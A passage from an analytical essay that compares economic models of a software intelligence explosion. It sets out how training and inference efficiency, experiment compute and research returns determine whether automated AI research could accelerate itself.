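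The two results have different consequences for an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu define as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. If σ is above 1, an explosion can happen as long as additional research labor outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if each improvement makes the next one so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would produce one. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible.

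### One efficiency or two

Most models of a software intelligence explosion start after AI has automated all research and ask whether progress then accelerates. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation in which a single number, *A*, stands for the quality of a laboratory's software:

*growth rate of A = constant × labor^λ / A^β*

The exponent λ is the effect of more research labor, and β is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The feedback loop also depends on how labor changes with *A*, and the model covers two cases. In the first, all progress is in inference efficiency, so doubling *A* doubles the number of researchers the laboratory can run. In the second, all progress is in training efficiency, which makes the researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Under the model's assumptions, these gains are worth a proportional increase in number. Labor is therefore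 proportional to *A* in both cases, and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

They take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% interval lies entirely above 1 in only one of the three. With the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of *A* takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. For simplicity, the calculation ignores shortages of compute or data.

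A gap can't arise in this model, because each case contains only one kind of efficiency. Chan and colleagues warn that the existing estimates of *r* for AI measure how training efficiency responded to research effort, although inference efficiency determines how many researchers a laboratory can run. It is unknown whether inference efficiency responds in the same way. They add that the estimates may be too high, because compute grew rapidly during the period studied and researchers may have credited some of its effects to software.

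Tadepalli defines efficiency as the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it has already automated, which is close to inference efficiency. He defines capability separately as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and finds that a self-sustaining acceleration needs enough of both. If only efficiency improves, the number of AI researchers grows, but the tasks that only humans can do delay the rest of the research. The laboratory has to spread a fixed amount of AI labor over more tasks if only capability improves.

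For each kind of progress, he calculates a return, which is the number of times it doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Both returns have to exceed 1. He calculates the return for efficiency by dividing its growth rate by that of research labor. His figures imply that efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The return for capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

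Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the ranges he considered reasonable. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and only the capability return did in another 37%. He cautions that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Both returns exceeded 1 in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the slowest fifth.

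The central result can fall above or below 1 depending on which efficiency estimate is used. If Tadepalli had used only the inference estimate of 3.22-fold a year, instead of averaging it with the training estimates, the return would be 1.36. With the energy measurements, which suggest about 1.8-fold a year, it would be 0.68.

Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out experiment compute. It enters the analysis only through an alternative measure of past research inputs, which grew faster than staff because spending on compute did. This measure forms one end of his range and lowers the return for efficiency to 0.80.

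If research also needs experiments and labor is a poor substitute for them, his reasoning would lead to a third condition. The number of experiments would have to grow at least as fast as research inputs did in the past, which was 2.4-fold a year by the count of staff and 3.2-fold by the broader measure. For experiments of a fixed capability, training efficiency would have to grow that fast. Ho's 2024 estimate of roughly 3-fold a year is above the lower threshold but below the higher one, and the 2.1-fold rate from the retraining experiments is below both. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of near-frontier experiments could never grow fast enough.

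### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes both uses of compute but doesn't specify how they combine. It focuses instead on how much each step of the feedback loop responds to the one before. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models increase research effort, and more research effort improves algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three responses is greater than 1.

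The paper measures capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scaling studies suggest that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year, so the response of algorithms to research effort is about 1. With these values, the condition holds if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. The paper puts the current figure at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. The product of the three responses is therefore about 0.6, so the feedback adds to progress but can't yet sustain an acceleration without more chips or people.

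The paper also offers a way to calculate this response from spending:

*response of research effort to capability = γ × inference's share of research spending*

The factor γ, between about 0.15 and 0.3, measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. The paper found no data on inference's share. To reach 15% at the higher value of γ, a laboratory would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers. At the lower value, even spending the whole budget would fall just short.

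These two methods seem to disagree. A rough calculation from OpenAI's figures suggests that agents take about 6% of its research compute. If so, the spending formula gives a response of less than 2%, far below the other method's 9%. The formula assumes that laboratories already divide their budgets in the best way, but they may still be learning how much to spend on agents. The 9% comes largely from people's reports of their own productivity, which could easily be too high.

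A gap would also affect the feedback loop between AI capability and research effort. If σ is below 1 and inference efficiency improves faster than training efficiency, the best share of compute to spend on AI researchers falls. According to the spending formula, each further gain in capability then adds less to research effort.

### Whether automation would widen the gap

Each of these models either treats the two efficiencies as one number or takes their growth rates from past data. But automated researchers would work on both and might improve one faster than the other.

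*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources. It gives optimising inference as an example and designing new architectures as a counterexample. This pattern fits what laboratories have reported, and a shortage of experiments would strengthen it.

The paper shows how such one-sided progress could produce a burst of acceleration that then fades. Suppose a laboratory needs two processes, and AI improves only the second. If their compute costs add up, overall efficiency is given by

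*1 / overall efficiency = 1 / efficiency of the first + 1 / efficiency of the second*

Suppose a fixed amount of output requires two processes, each using one unit of compute, for a total of 2. Making the second process ten times as efficient reduces the total to 1.1, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold gain reduces the total to 1.01, which raises overall efficiency by only 9%. The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory in which every AI researcher needs a fixed number of experiments, where training experiments are the first process and running the researchers is the second.

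Serving gains may also run out sooner. According to the paper, faster kernels soon reach the chip's limit, whereas other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude.

Scarce experiments also have an opposing effect, because they make training efficiency more valuable. When compute is split optimally between AI researchers and experiments, a 1% efficiency gain in either use raises research effort by 1% times that use's share of the compute. With a fourfold gap and σ = 0.5, experiments get two thirds of the compute, so a 1% gain in training efficiency adds 0.67% to research effort, and a 1% gain in inference efficiency adds 0.33%.

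Training efficiency also makes models of a given capability smaller, so they take less compute to run. Under the square-root rule, this adds another 0.17%. The total of 0.83% is two and a half times the gain from serving. The laboratory could instead keep the model the same size and get more capable AI researchers, who might choose experiments better.

A laboratory that planned ahead would therefore direct more of its researchers and experiments to training methods as the gap grew. Whether this closed the gap would depend on how much harder those methods are to improve. If a gain in training efficiency were worth two and a half times as much as a gain in inference efficiency but took five times as much research, the inference gain would still be the better choice.

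The incentive also depends on which experiments are useful. If only near-frontier experiments are, better training methods don't increase their number, and the 0.67% disappears. The remaining 0.17% is half of what the same gain in serving would add. Better training would still improve the models, which is the purpose of the research, but it would no longer relieve the shortage of experiments. The gap would therefore be least likely to correct itself if research needs near-frontier experiments, which is also when it does the most harm.
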